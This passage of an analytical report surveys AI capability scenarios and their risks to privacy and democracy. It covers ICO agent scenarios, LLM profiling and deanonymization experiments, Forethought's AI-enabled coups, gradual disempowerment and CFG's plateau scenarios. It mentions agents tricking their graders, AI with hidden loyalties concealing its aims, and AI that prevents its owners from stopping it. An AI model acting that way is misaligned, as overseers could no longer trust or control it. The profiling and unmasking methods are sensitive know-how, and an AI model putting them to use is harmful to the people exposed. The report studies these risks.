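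In "Just good enough to be everywhere", companies build equally weak agents into shopping apps, banking portals and government services, because of aggressive marketing or because users find the agents adequate. Agents send personal information to the wrong recipients, collect it without a legal basis and create security holes. They also generate false information about people on a large scale. According to the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, this false information can spread when one agent makes up a plausible fact and stores it or passes it on, and other agents treat it as true. The buyer's finance agent might mistake a single payment for a regular debt. If a lender's agent copied the debt into its records and refused credit, the buyer would have to trace the error through several companies before anyone could correct it.

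In Agents in waiting, agents work well, but cost, public distrust and unclear liability keep most organisations from using them. Mistakes are rare, and most harm comes from the misuse of effective agents, which intrude on people's lives or take information out of their control. Pilot projects use very sensitive data, and developers may care more about proving that an agent works than about privacy. For example, a bank might pilot the finance agent with a few hundred customers. The agent reads years of a customer's transactions to plan their spending, and infers an illness from payments to a clinic. The budget is right, but the bank now holds medical information that the customer never meant to give it.

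In the Ubiquitous agents scenario, equally strong agents operate throughout the economy and constantly exchange personal information, and harm arises from agents "working as intended". Anyone can tell an agent to find and combine facts about another person, and people who cannot program can build systems that process personal data. If a buyer's agent, while negotiating with a retailer's agent, mentions that the buyer's old machine has broken and there is a baby at home, the retailer's agent can infer that the buyer cannot wait and hold out for a higher price, without either agent malfunctioning. Researchers have begun to test for this kind of leak. In *InferPriv* (2026), a language model sees only the message that an assistant sent for its user, and has up to three guesses at something private about that user.

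### From errors to intended use

In these scenarios, most harm from weak agents comes from errors such as leaked or false personal data, while most harm from strong agents comes from misuse and from systems that do what their owners want. This difference affects which legal rules protect people. UK law requires organisations to keep personal information accurate and to correct it promptly, which helps the buyer with the imaginary debt but doesn't help against a retailer whose inference is correct. In the retailer's case, the regulator has to decide whether it had a clear purpose, used more information than it needed, or did something customers could not reasonably expect, and these questions are harder to settle than whether a debt exists.

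The regulator's workload also differs between the scenarios. In "Scarce, simple agents", the ICO expects a manageable number of complaints about bad experiences and data breaches. In "Just good enough to be everywhere", it expects high demand for intervention, and its staff become very familiar with this type of complaint. In "Agents in waiting", investigations are few but complex, and no two are alike. In "Ubiquitous agents", investigations are highly complex, and agents are also part of the regulator's everyday work because mistakes are hard to find among so much activity.

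Adoption therefore mainly determines the number of cases, while capability mainly determines how difficult they are. Better agents reduce the number of cases only if few people use them. A regulator preparing for many routine complaints would hire caseworkers and write standard remedies. One preparing for strong agents would need investigators who can work out from logs what several companies' agents did to one another's data.

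### What a single measure of capability leaves out

The shift from error to misuse follows partly from how the ICO defines capability. Its definition combines autonomy, reliability, the complexity of the goals an agent can handle, and alignment (how well the agent's behaviour matches what people want). By this definition, a highly capable agent is reliable and so makes fewer errors per task. The list of possible factors in the ICO's annex had kept autonomy, reliability and controllability separate.

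The ICO accepts that these qualities may not improve together, and gives the example of agents that become much faster but no more reliable. It still considered one combined factor sufficient. If autonomy, reliability and controllability can each be low or high, there are eight kinds of agent, and the grid includes only the two in which all three are low or all three are high. An agent that worked alone for days and still made up facts could do more damage than any weak agent in the grid, because nobody would be checking the intermediate steps. An agent that was excellent at its task but hard to control might collect personal information because it was useful, without its owner's authorisation.

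The best AI models of late 2026, for example, completed week-long software tasks only about half the time. They would score high on the complexity of their goals but low on reliability, so it is unclear which half of the grid they belong in.

Errors may also remain a serious problem even if reliability does improve. The number of errors that nobody catches is

U = N × e × (1 − q)

where N is the number of tasks agents do, e is the share they get wrong, and q is the share of errors that people catch. To use invented numbers, suppose weak agents do 100 million tasks a year, get 5% wrong, and people catch 90% of the errors. That leaves 500,000. If strong agents do 2 billion tasks, get only 0.5% wrong, but people have stopped checking and catch 10% of the errors, 9 million remain. Harm from misuse could grow as the ICO expects while harm from errors grew as well.

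### The limits of the high end

The ICO excluded AGI from the report. Even at the high end of capability, it assumes that agents will not advance AI research so radically that capability grows exponentially, though some agents can write and edit their own code. It also assumes some progress in managing and controlling agents.

The ICO expects better control because developers are already working on it and organisations want reliable technology. Those are good reasons to expect investment, but they do not guarantee success. In the ICO's own scenario of weak agents in every app, companies deploy unreliable technology anyway. The UK government's Take-Off scenario also shows that very capable AI may not be well controlled.

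The ICO gives less explanation for leaving out AGI and faster AI research. According to the ICO's *Introduction*, interviewees found it hard to predict agents more than two years ahead and suggested that improvement in language models might slow or stop in the short to medium term. The ICO also wanted to separate hype from real potential. These reasons were defensible in January 2026 but are weaker now that METR has found signs of AI speeding up research at Anthropic.

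Because the ICO sets the high end there and focuses on organisations' legal duties, it gives little attention to some large privacy questions. It warns that agents can rapidly infer sensitive traits, and that a personal assistant with access to many services increases the risk of surveillance. But it treats inference mainly as a compliance problem for an organisation with a stated purpose. It does not examine what happens when profiling is so cheap that anyone can profile almost everyone, or when a government can read all the messages it collects without employing analysts. Governments appear in the scenarios mainly as providers of public services.

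Cheap software that reads text about as well as a competent clerk would be enough for either possibility, so neither depends on AGI. More capable AI could also run an entire investigation, from choosing suspects to befriending them online.

### Experiments on profiling and identification

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how cheaply AI can build a profile of a person. The researchers gave an agent only the names and main affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The agent searched the web, used what it found to choose further searches, and combined facts from different sites. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per person, and 93% of them were correct. Human experts spent about 18 minutes on each person and found 15 facts, all correct.

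Chen and colleagues put the cost of profiling a person at under $3. At $3 each, a government could profile 50 million adults for $150 million. The experiment probably overstates what a government would find, because academics leave an unusually detailed public record. If a government did find as much about everyone, the profiles would also contain more than 300 million false statements, adding the harm of error to the harm of intrusion.

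AI can also do the reverse and find the name behind anonymous writing. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. These users had not hidden their identities, so people who try to stay anonymous would be harder to find.

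Searching a whole population creates a further difficulty, because most accounts will not belong to anyone on the searcher's list. Lermen and colleagues express the share of the system's answers that are correct as

P = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)f)

π is the share of accounts whose owner is on the list. Of those accounts, the system matches a share t correctly and a share m to the wrong person. It also wrongly matches a share f of the accounts whose owner is not on the list. With invented values of 50% for t, 2% for m and 1% for f, 96% of the system's matches are correct if every owner is on the list, but only 33% are correct if one in 100 is.

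A searcher can reduce these mistakes by accepting only the most confident matches. In tests on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that their method could find about 9% of the people on the list, with 90% of its answers correct, when only one account in 10,000 had a match. Mass identification could therefore expose many people, even though it would miss most.

Both experiments relied on web searches. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify who wrote a single text, with no internet access and no list of candidates. The main test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One member of the team, a former programme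 chair of the conference, ran this test himself so that the others never saw the reviews.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the conference reviews, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the open-weight model in the test, did so for only 5%. Claude also gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. On recent public texts, 87% of its answers with a reported confidence of at least 25% were correct, so someone using it could ignore the less confident answers and trust most of the rest.

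The results depend heavily on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it reported being very familiar with, but of none of the 91 stories by writers unknown to it. People who have published little are much safer from this method, although an agent with web search might still find them through the facts they mention.

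### Whether the ability has arrived

The ICO lists easy searching and combining of personal information among the harms of its Ubiquitous agents scenario. AI could already do this for people with a large public record when the ICO published its scenarios, since the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment had all come out by then. The experiments did not measure how many people use AI this way, so late 2026 might still resemble the Agents in waiting scenario for this task.

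Models' ability to identify an author from a single text also undermines one of the ICO's main conclusions, that privacy depends on design choices such as which data and tools an agent can access. Desai and colleagues gave the models no tools or databases. Restricting an agent's access would not stop its model from using its training to recognise a writer. Deleting old posts does not remove them from existing models either. The models tested rarely refused to name an author. Having AI rewrite a text only partly hides its author, because the content still provides clues.

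If AI progress stopped now, these abilities would remain, and the harm would depend on who used them and whether AI companies blocked requests to do so. Continued progress would probably let models identify more writers. Fable 5.2 scored higher on the conference reviews than Opus 5.5, which had come out less than two months earlier and scored 49%. Longer reasoning also raised Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit users it rated a little familiar, from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest.

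More capable AI could also protect people. In *Innovation opportunities*, the ICO hopes for agents that compare a website's privacy policy with their user's wishes, or choose between contracts without revealing the user's personal details to the companies offering them. It associates such agents with its high-capability scenarios. They could limit what a person discloses in future, but they could not withdraw the writing that existing models have already used to learn to recognise that person.

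## Concentration of power under fast progress, slow progress and a plateau

A government could learn a great deal about its citizens from cheap profiling, but it would still need police officers, judges and soldiers to act on what it learned. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what could happen if AI replaced those people too. The paper, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, assumes very fast progress. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose power without a sudden jump in AI's abilities. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has described what might happen if progress levels off.

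### What Forethought assumes AI can do

The AI in Forethought's analysis surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyberattacks. It also does physical work through robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. This threshold is higher than both AGI as usually defined and the OECD's Progress Accelerates trajectory, because neither requires robots to match people at physical work.

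Forethought wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI would plausibly surpass human experts within 5 or 10 years (by 2030 or 2035). These dates rest on expert judgement, and experts disagree. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. If that estimate is right, robots that replace whole armies may not arrive until the 2040s. AI that outperforms experts at planning or hacking could come much earlier, since neither requires a body.

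### Why rulers need cooperation

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run ministries, and workers to produce what the state taxes. Any of them can refuse, leak plans or go on strike. Forethought attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

A plot that needs more people is harder to keep secret because any of them may expose it. To use invented numbers, if a plot needs 500 people and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. Real plotters influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but a smaller group can still keep a secret more easily.

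A leader with an obedient AI workforce could seize and keep power with less help from other people. The leader would not have to automate a whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when other forces did not intervene. After a coup, strikes would be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even use AI to replace the supporters who had helped with the coup.

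All of this depends on whom the AI obeys. Forethought does not expect AI to be blindly loyal to leaders by default, because many people would press for systems that follow the law. Robots that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better safeguard than human soldiers, whom a plotter can bribe or frighten. But leaders have the authority and motive to demand obedience. A military crisis could also rush the robots into service before anyone had decided what they should do when a commander's order conflicts with the law.

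The ruler would also still need people to make chips, generate electricity and repair robots, unless AI had replaced them as well. So keeping power without any cooperation requires much more automation than seizing it.

### How many copies could run by 2030

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system. The calculation is

N = C / b

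where C is the number of operations a second that the company's chips can perform, and b is the number that one copy needs to think at human speed. Forethought takes b to be between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, a range based on estimates for the human brain. An AI system can work 8,760 hours a year, almost five times as many as an average American worker, so Forethought multiplies N by about five. The result is equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion human workers, which implies that C is about 10²³, or roughly 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

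Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in 2025, so reaching 100 million would take a 91-fold increase. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's spending on computing is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. With threefold annual growth, OpenAI would reach 100 million in just over four years, by late 2029. At 2025 prices, however, its annual bill would rise from about $13 billion to $1.2 trillion, so reaching 100 million would require much cheaper chips or extraordinary investment.

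Forethought's figure also seems to assume that every chip runs copies at full speed. OpenAI used less than half of its chips to run models in 2025, and Epoch AI assumed that those chips achieved 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed. The models performed about 10²⁵ operations a day, roughly a tenth of all the chips' theoretical capacity. If that share stayed the same, Forethought's range for 2030 would fall to between 500,000 and 5 billion workers.

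Epoch AI also made an estimate based on tokens (short pieces of text) rather than on estimates for the brain. OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so by that measure the models did the work of 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by 10¹⁵ operations a second for each brain gives about 100,000 people.

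If future models needed no more computation per task, a 91-fold increase in computing power would raise Epoch AI's figure of 7 million copies to about 640 million by 2030. "Millions or billions" is therefore a reasonable range, though nobody can narrow it much.

The number of copies is a poor guide to what they can do. Epoch AI counted only work that AI could already perform, and the 7 million digital workers of 2025 could not have staffed a ministry or an army. Forethought also expects AI companies to direct far more labour towards military research than the whole world does today. The world has about 20 million researchers and developers in all fields, so the low estimate of 5 million AI workers would not clearly be enough for that unless each was much more productive than a person. Copies running in data centres would also need robots to do physical work such as patrolling streets. Forethought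 cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but that would require building the factories first.

### Which risk factors need a take-off

Forethought identifies three developments that would make coups more likely. Leaders could replace their staff with AI that is openly loyal to them. AI could have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while favouring someone else. A few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves.

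| Risk factor | Does AI have to replace staff widely? | Does it need a take-off? |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | Yes, in the government or armed forces | No |
| AI with hidden loyalties | Yes, in important institutions | No, but a large technical lead makes detection harder |
| Exclusive access to the best AI | No | Usually, because the lead has to be large |

A government could replace its staff with openly loyal AI over 20 years of steady progress, starting with clerks and ending with soldiers. The AI would have to be good enough to do these jobs, but not to improve its own design. The speed of progress matters mainly because it determines how much time courts and parliaments have to object. Adoption matters more, since a country that keeps people in its army and electoral commission avoids most of this risk however capable AI becomes.

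Hidden loyalties also require institutions to rely on AI. Researchers have shown on a small scale that a model can conceal its aims, and Forethought expects such aims to be hard to detect. A take-off would make detection harder by putting one developer so far ahead that outside inspectors could not understand its systems. With slower progress, several companies of similar ability could check one another's work.

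Exclusive access to advanced AI could concentrate power regardless of how much AI the rest of society has adopted. A small group with much better AI than anyone else could use it for political strategy, cyberattacks or military research, even if every soldier and official was still human. Automated AI research is the most direct way to get such a lead. Very high development costs or a government monopoly could also restrict access, but exclusive access would be worth much less without a large gap in capability.

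By late 2026, AI had progressed much further in mathematics and software than in robotics, so exclusive access to AI's cognitive abilities could become a problem years before robots can replace soldiers. Forethought, by contrast, thinks the dangerous abilities might all arrive around the same time, once AI automates both software and hardware research.

Forethought also describes a more ordinary danger. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. Cheap AI would let them search every tax return for mistakes, and a ruler could then prosecute only opponents for theirs. This could happen with the AI of 2026, without a take-off or AI that surpasses experts, so a plateau would not prevent it.

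### From one coup to control of the world

Hadshar is concerned with a more extreme outcome, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. A successful coup in one country would not be enough to bring this about, since no government today has that much power. She expects the danger to come from a combination of power grabs, great wealth and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening.

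In her illustrative scenario, a fictional American company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, with rivals only months behind. The US government, afraid that China will overtake it, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and by 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The executives never need to stage a coup, because their AI systems write the council's proposals, assess the options and supply most of what the public reads.

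The scenario begins with a take-off, but several later steps are political choices. The government could have kept the companies separate, used competing AI advisers or blocked the merger that gives Apex control of most American computing power. Slower progress would give officials more chances to make those choices and more time to notice a mistake.

Hadshar also considers whether one country or company could become richer than the rest of the world combined. If it starts with a share s of world output and grows at a rate g while everyone else grows at h, then after t years

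share / (1 − share) = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 + g) / (1 + h)]^t

If a country with a quarter of world output tripled its economy while others stagnated, as in her scenario, it would end up with half. If everyone else grew by 3% a year, reaching 99% would take about 24 years of 30% annual growth, or 87 years of 10% growth. The country's advantage in AI would have to last all that time, so a burst of progress that left rivals a year behind would not be enough if they then caught up.

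Hadshar accepts that runaway improvement in AI might not happen, or might end quickly and let rivals catch up. A competitive market could also give most people access to similar models and make abilities more equal.

### Slow progress to a high level of capability

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people gradually lose influence because the economy, the state and culture no longer need them. This can happen without a jump in AI capability, a plot to seize power or an AI rebellion.

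They argue that these systems serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also need people to function, which gives governments and firms a selfish reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. A government loses revenue when its citizens cannot work if it is funded by taxes on wages, but not if it is funded by taxes on AI companies.

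Some states already rely on revenue that depends little on their citizens' work. Forethought cites research on the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals often become less accountable. The comparison supports the idea that relying less on citizens' work can make governments less accountable, but it doesn't show that this is inevitable. Norway, for instance, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

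Competition creates pressure to hand work over to AI. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to one that does not, and a worker who expects AI to take over a profession has less reason to train for it. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money lobbying against limits on it. A country that tried to protect human jobs by law would face both this lobbying and competition from countries without such a law.

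Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or government payments, but AI makes a growing share of economic decisions. This could happen even if wages rose, because labour's share of income can shrink in a growing economy, as in Korinek and Suh's model. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food or housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

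"Gradual" describes how fast the change happens, not how capable AI becomes. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become more competitive than people in "almost all societal functions", including decision-making, art and companionship. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they combine gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted technological progress.

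Suppose, as an invented example, that people start out better than AI at all roles. If the share of roles in which they are still better shrinks by 5% a year, it falls to a tenth after about 45 years. If it shrinks by 20% a year, this takes about ten years. But if AI levels off when people are still better at half of all roles, the share never reaches a tenth, and governments and businesses continue to need people. Slower progress delays disempowerment, while a plateau at a low enough level prevents it from becoming complete.

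### Misalignment or power concentration under another name

Critics can object that this is not a separate danger. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners keep control, and the problem is that too few people own AI. Otherwise, the problem is misalignment. Researchers already study both problems and have proposed remedies for them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough to keep people in control. Suppose 100 banks each use an AI that does exactly what the board asks. Every board would prefer to keep people in charge of lending, but a bank that does so alone is slower and loses its customers. All 100 therefore hand their lending to AI, and people lose control of it without any AI disobeying or any one person taking over.

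They also argue that AI will do so much work so quickly that people will be unable to supervise it closely. Power could then pass to the AI systems, even if a few people still legally owned them.

The example of the banks shows that people can lose influence without misaligned AI or a dictator. It is less clear that this loss could continue until nobody had any control. AI that could run a bank could also warn its owners where competition was leading and help them negotiate an agreement to stop. If the owners ignored the warning because they were getting richer, power would have become concentrated in their hands. If they wanted to stop and their systems prevented it, that would be misalignment in the ordinary sense. A complete loss of human control therefore seems to require either misalignment or concentrated power, unless competition between countries prevents any agreement.

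The distinction still matters for policy because inspectors who tested each bank's AI would find nothing wrong with it. To detect the problem, a government would have to measure how many decisions people still make, or how much of its revenue still depends on their work.

### What happens to power in a plateau

CFG's *The future of AI*, published in July 2025, varies the speed of progress and the concentration of development. Either automated AI research produces rapid progress, or progress levels off and companies turn to narrower products. Either one actor dominates development or several compete. CFG combined these possibilities with other factors to create five scenarios, each with two endings.

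In the Plateau scenario, companies run out of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Investors lose interest. By 2027, small, cheap models run on phones and laptops, some companies publish the weights of their older models, and European developers have nearly caught up with American and Chinese ones. Defence analysts conclude that AI will not give any country a decisive military advantage.

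In one ending, "A bright winter", a last enormous training run brings only modest gains. AI share prices crash and many start-ups close. By 2029 nearly everyone can use good AI, and people have had time to adapt to it. But the largest companies survive the crash most easily because they have established customers and government contracts. A plateau could therefore spread the technology more widely while leaving fewer companies to sell it.

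In the other ending, "Decentralised mayhem", wide access leads back to central control. A company releases a powerful open-weight model, and others soon remove its safeguards. Criminals use it to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then ban the publication of large models, the EU creates a cyber police force with emergency powers, and small businesses have to buy protection from the companies that sell closed models.

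This second ending begins when the enormous training run succeeds and makes AI agents much more reliable, so it does not really describe a plateau. Because the two endings differ in both capability and misuse, a reader can't tell whether a true plateau with open-weight models would also cause a backlash.

In CFG's Big AI scenario, AI is more capable but still makes mistakes and needs human supervision. Power becomes concentrated anyway, because success depends on access to computing power and the United States moves to restrict open-weight models after a series of deepfake crises. In one ending, a handful of companies have so much control over AI that even governments cannot challenge them. The companies' power comes from customers having no alternative, and does not require AI that can replace soldiers or officials.

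The Plateau scenario had not come true by late 2026, when CFG expected progress to have levelled off and money for larger models to have run out. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Models still learn to trick their graders, as CFG predicted, but they have kept improving.

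If progress levelled off now, exclusive access would become less dangerous as others caught up, and robots would not replace soldiers. Governments could still use AI clerks to watch and prosecute people. The owners of the most chips would also keep an advantage, because they could run many more copies of the same model than others could.

### How long a leader stays ahead

The lag between the leading companies' models and open-weight models shows how quickly almost anyone can get capabilities that only those companies had. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at around three months in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index.

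The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters more for seizing power than most subjects do. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months for two other models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

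Public benchmarks may make trailing models look better than they are, because developers can train their models on similar questions. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Even ten months is much less than the 18 months the UK government assumed in Transformation Economy.

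All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use, and companies may have better ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, after Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They gave no measurement, so outsiders can't tell how many months ahead the internal models are. But an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which suggests that the gap was substantial in at least one field.

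The two lags add together. If internal models were six months ahead of public ones (an invented figure) and open-weight models were four months behind the public ones, most of the world would be ten months behind the companies' own staff.

The size of the advantage from a ten-month lead depends on the speed of progress. If the leader's time horizon doubles every D months and a follower is L months behind, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/D) times as long as the follower's.

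| Doubling time | Follower 4 months behind | Follower 10 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times as long | 2.7 times |
| 3.6 months | 2.2 times | 6.9 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 1,024 times |

If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the pace of late 2026, a leader with a ten-month lead could complete tasks about seven times as long as its followers could. In a take-off, the same ten-month lead would be an enormous advantage. In a plateau, followers would catch up within ten months. The short lags measured so far are therefore good evidence against lasting dominance if progress continues at its present pace, but weak evidence against it in a take-off.

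A long time horizon also doesn't translate directly into political power. The ability to complete tasks that take a human seven weeks, rather than one, may be decisive in designing a weapon but add almost nothing when persuading a general.

Competition between the leading AI companies also protects against concentration of power. In November 2026, for example, the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic were about equally capable. Forethought considers coups much more likely if one project is far ahead. It still sees a serious risk if several companies are equal, because the executives of any of them might keep the best systems for themselves.

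The companies might also restrict access for safety reasons. Mills reported that staff were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally, because they did not know how to control them. This could prevent some accidents and misuse, but it would also create the exclusive access that Forethought fears. Open-weight models might also fall further behind, since their developers could no longer study the best models or train on their answers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Forethought instead proposes sharing dangerous capabilities with auditors and several branches of government, even when the public cannot have them.

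### Whether severity justifies studying an unlikely outcome

Forethought considers the AI it assumes probable enough to study, given how serious the consequences would be and how few people have examined them. It does not claim that such AI is certain to arrive. A summary of an interview with Davidson, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives an estimated 10% chance of AI-enabled coups over 30 years.

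That estimate depends heavily on the capability trajectory. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 70% chance that AI reaches the necessary level within 30 years. A 10% overall chance of a coup then implies a chance of about 14% once such AI exists. Someone who expected a long plateau might put the chance of reaching that level at 20%, which would make the overall chance of a coup about 3%. A 3% chance that a government is overthrown is still far too high to ignore, so the case for research does not depend on expecting a take-off.

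The severity of the outcome is even harder to estimate than its probability. Forethought suggests that coup leaders could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would last 100 years on average, while one with a 0.01% chance would last 10,000. An untestable assumption about the annual chance of collapse can therefore change the estimated harm by a factor of 100.

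Modest precautions avoid this problem. Forethought recommends that companies keep records of how their staff use powerful models, let independent auditors check the models for hidden loyalties, and require several people to approve sensitive work. It also wants armies to buy AI from more than one supplier. These measures would also help against ordinary fraud and espionage, so they could be worth adopting even if AI levelled off. Forethought admits that some would slow companies down.

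Severity is a much poorer guide when a precaution against one disaster makes another more likely. Putting all advanced AI under one government project could slow an arms race and improve security, but Forethought warns that it would make a coup easier. Publishing model weights would spread power more widely, but it could also lead to the cyberattacks described in CFG's second Plateau ending. Since all of these outcomes are severe, a government has to judge which is more likely, which requires a view on whether AI is heading for a take-off or a plateau.

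Hadshar ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but she advises most people to keep it in mind instead of working on it directly, because research is at an early stage and badly executed plans could backfire. Kulveit and colleagues offer even less to a government that wants to act now, since they believe that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. Their argument about severity supports funding research and measurements of human influence, but not yet any particular law.

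## Democracy under present-day AI, persuasive agents and general intelligence

The coups Forethought describes require AI that can replace soldiers and officials. Most writers on AI and democracy assume less capable AI. They often disagree because they assume different kinds, and each could be right about the kind they describe. A writer who expects institutions to take decades to adopt AI will worry about struggling newspapers and slow regulators, while one who expects AGI within five years may ask whether rulers will still need their citizens.

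Different AI capabilities also endanger different parts of democracy. AI that writes and converses affects the information voters rely on. AI that can do an official's job affects how the state applies its laws to individual people. AI and robots that could replace most workers and soldiers would affect citizens' bargaining power, which comes from their ability to withhold work, taxes or obedience.

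### Slow adoption and resilient institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. They expect large effects to take decades, even if invention became arbitrarily fast, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit.

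Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will probably keep improving rather than plateau, and they describe a future with AI far more advanced than in 2025. But if they are right that adoption will be slow, most of the AI that governments use over the next few years will be close to today's.

To defend this premise, they cite their earlier list of about 50 ways in which organisations use software to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and child protection. In most cases, the software relies on statistical methods that are decades old. They also cite figures showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This is good evidence of slow adoption where mistakes have serious consequences or routines are hard to change. It is weaker evidence about propaganda, where a mistake does the sender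 little harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, the most important risks include democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. People and organisations would cause these harms by using AI for their own ends, and AI would amplify societies' existing weaknesses. Their analysis excludes military AI, so it does not cover coups.

Their main remedy is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep working. They recommend protecting the free press, perhaps with taxes on AI companies, and bringing more technical expertise into government. They also want more competition, including open-weight models, and oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies or states. They admit that these last measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Most of their programme would be useful on any trajectory, but their support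 for open models depends on there being no take-off.

Slow adoption protects democracy less than it protects jobs. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. For misuse, their argument relies instead on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do, and their main examples are cybersecurity and biology. An electoral commission has no way to correct a false belief that is comparable to a software company finding and repairing a flaw.

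Gradual change would give institutions more time, but they would still need to know what was going wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggest that this can be hard. Makers of self-driving cars had reason to be careful because people could trace a crash to a company, and Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence. With social media, researchers still disagree about which harms the platforms caused, and regulators have acted slowly. Damage to public debate, like the harms of social media, is hard to trace to a particular company.

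### Election interference with the AI of 2024

In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues use "advanced AI" to mean systems that were already widely available, such as ChatGPT and generators of realistic images, audio and video. They don't defend this assumption about capability, which needs little defence because the systems already existed. *Nature Human Behaviour* published a version of the paper in October 2025.

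AI's effects on democracy can be divided into three groups. Epistemic effects change what citizens know, material effects change how elections and government work, and foundational effects change principles such as accountability. In January 2024, for example, voters in New Hampshire received an automated call in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged them from voting. Activists in several American states were also using a tool called EagleAI to challenge voter registrations in bulk, often on weak evidence. If they filed enough challenges just before a deadline, officials could not review them all. Both tactics require only that AI be cheap, not that it outperform people.

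The same systems could help voters. In one experiment, a language model suggested more polite wording to Americans who were arguing about gun control. They accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and their conversations improved. Summerfield and colleagues also discuss more speculative uses, such as holding an "election" on every government decision, with AI agents voting on behalf of the people they represent. The agents would need to model each person's views accurately.

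On persuasion, they concluded that the models of 2024 wrote political messages about as well as people did, so the main change was in cost. None of the three experiments they found showed that tailoring a message to its reader made a significant difference. They warned that new models could change this assessment.

### Swarms of agents

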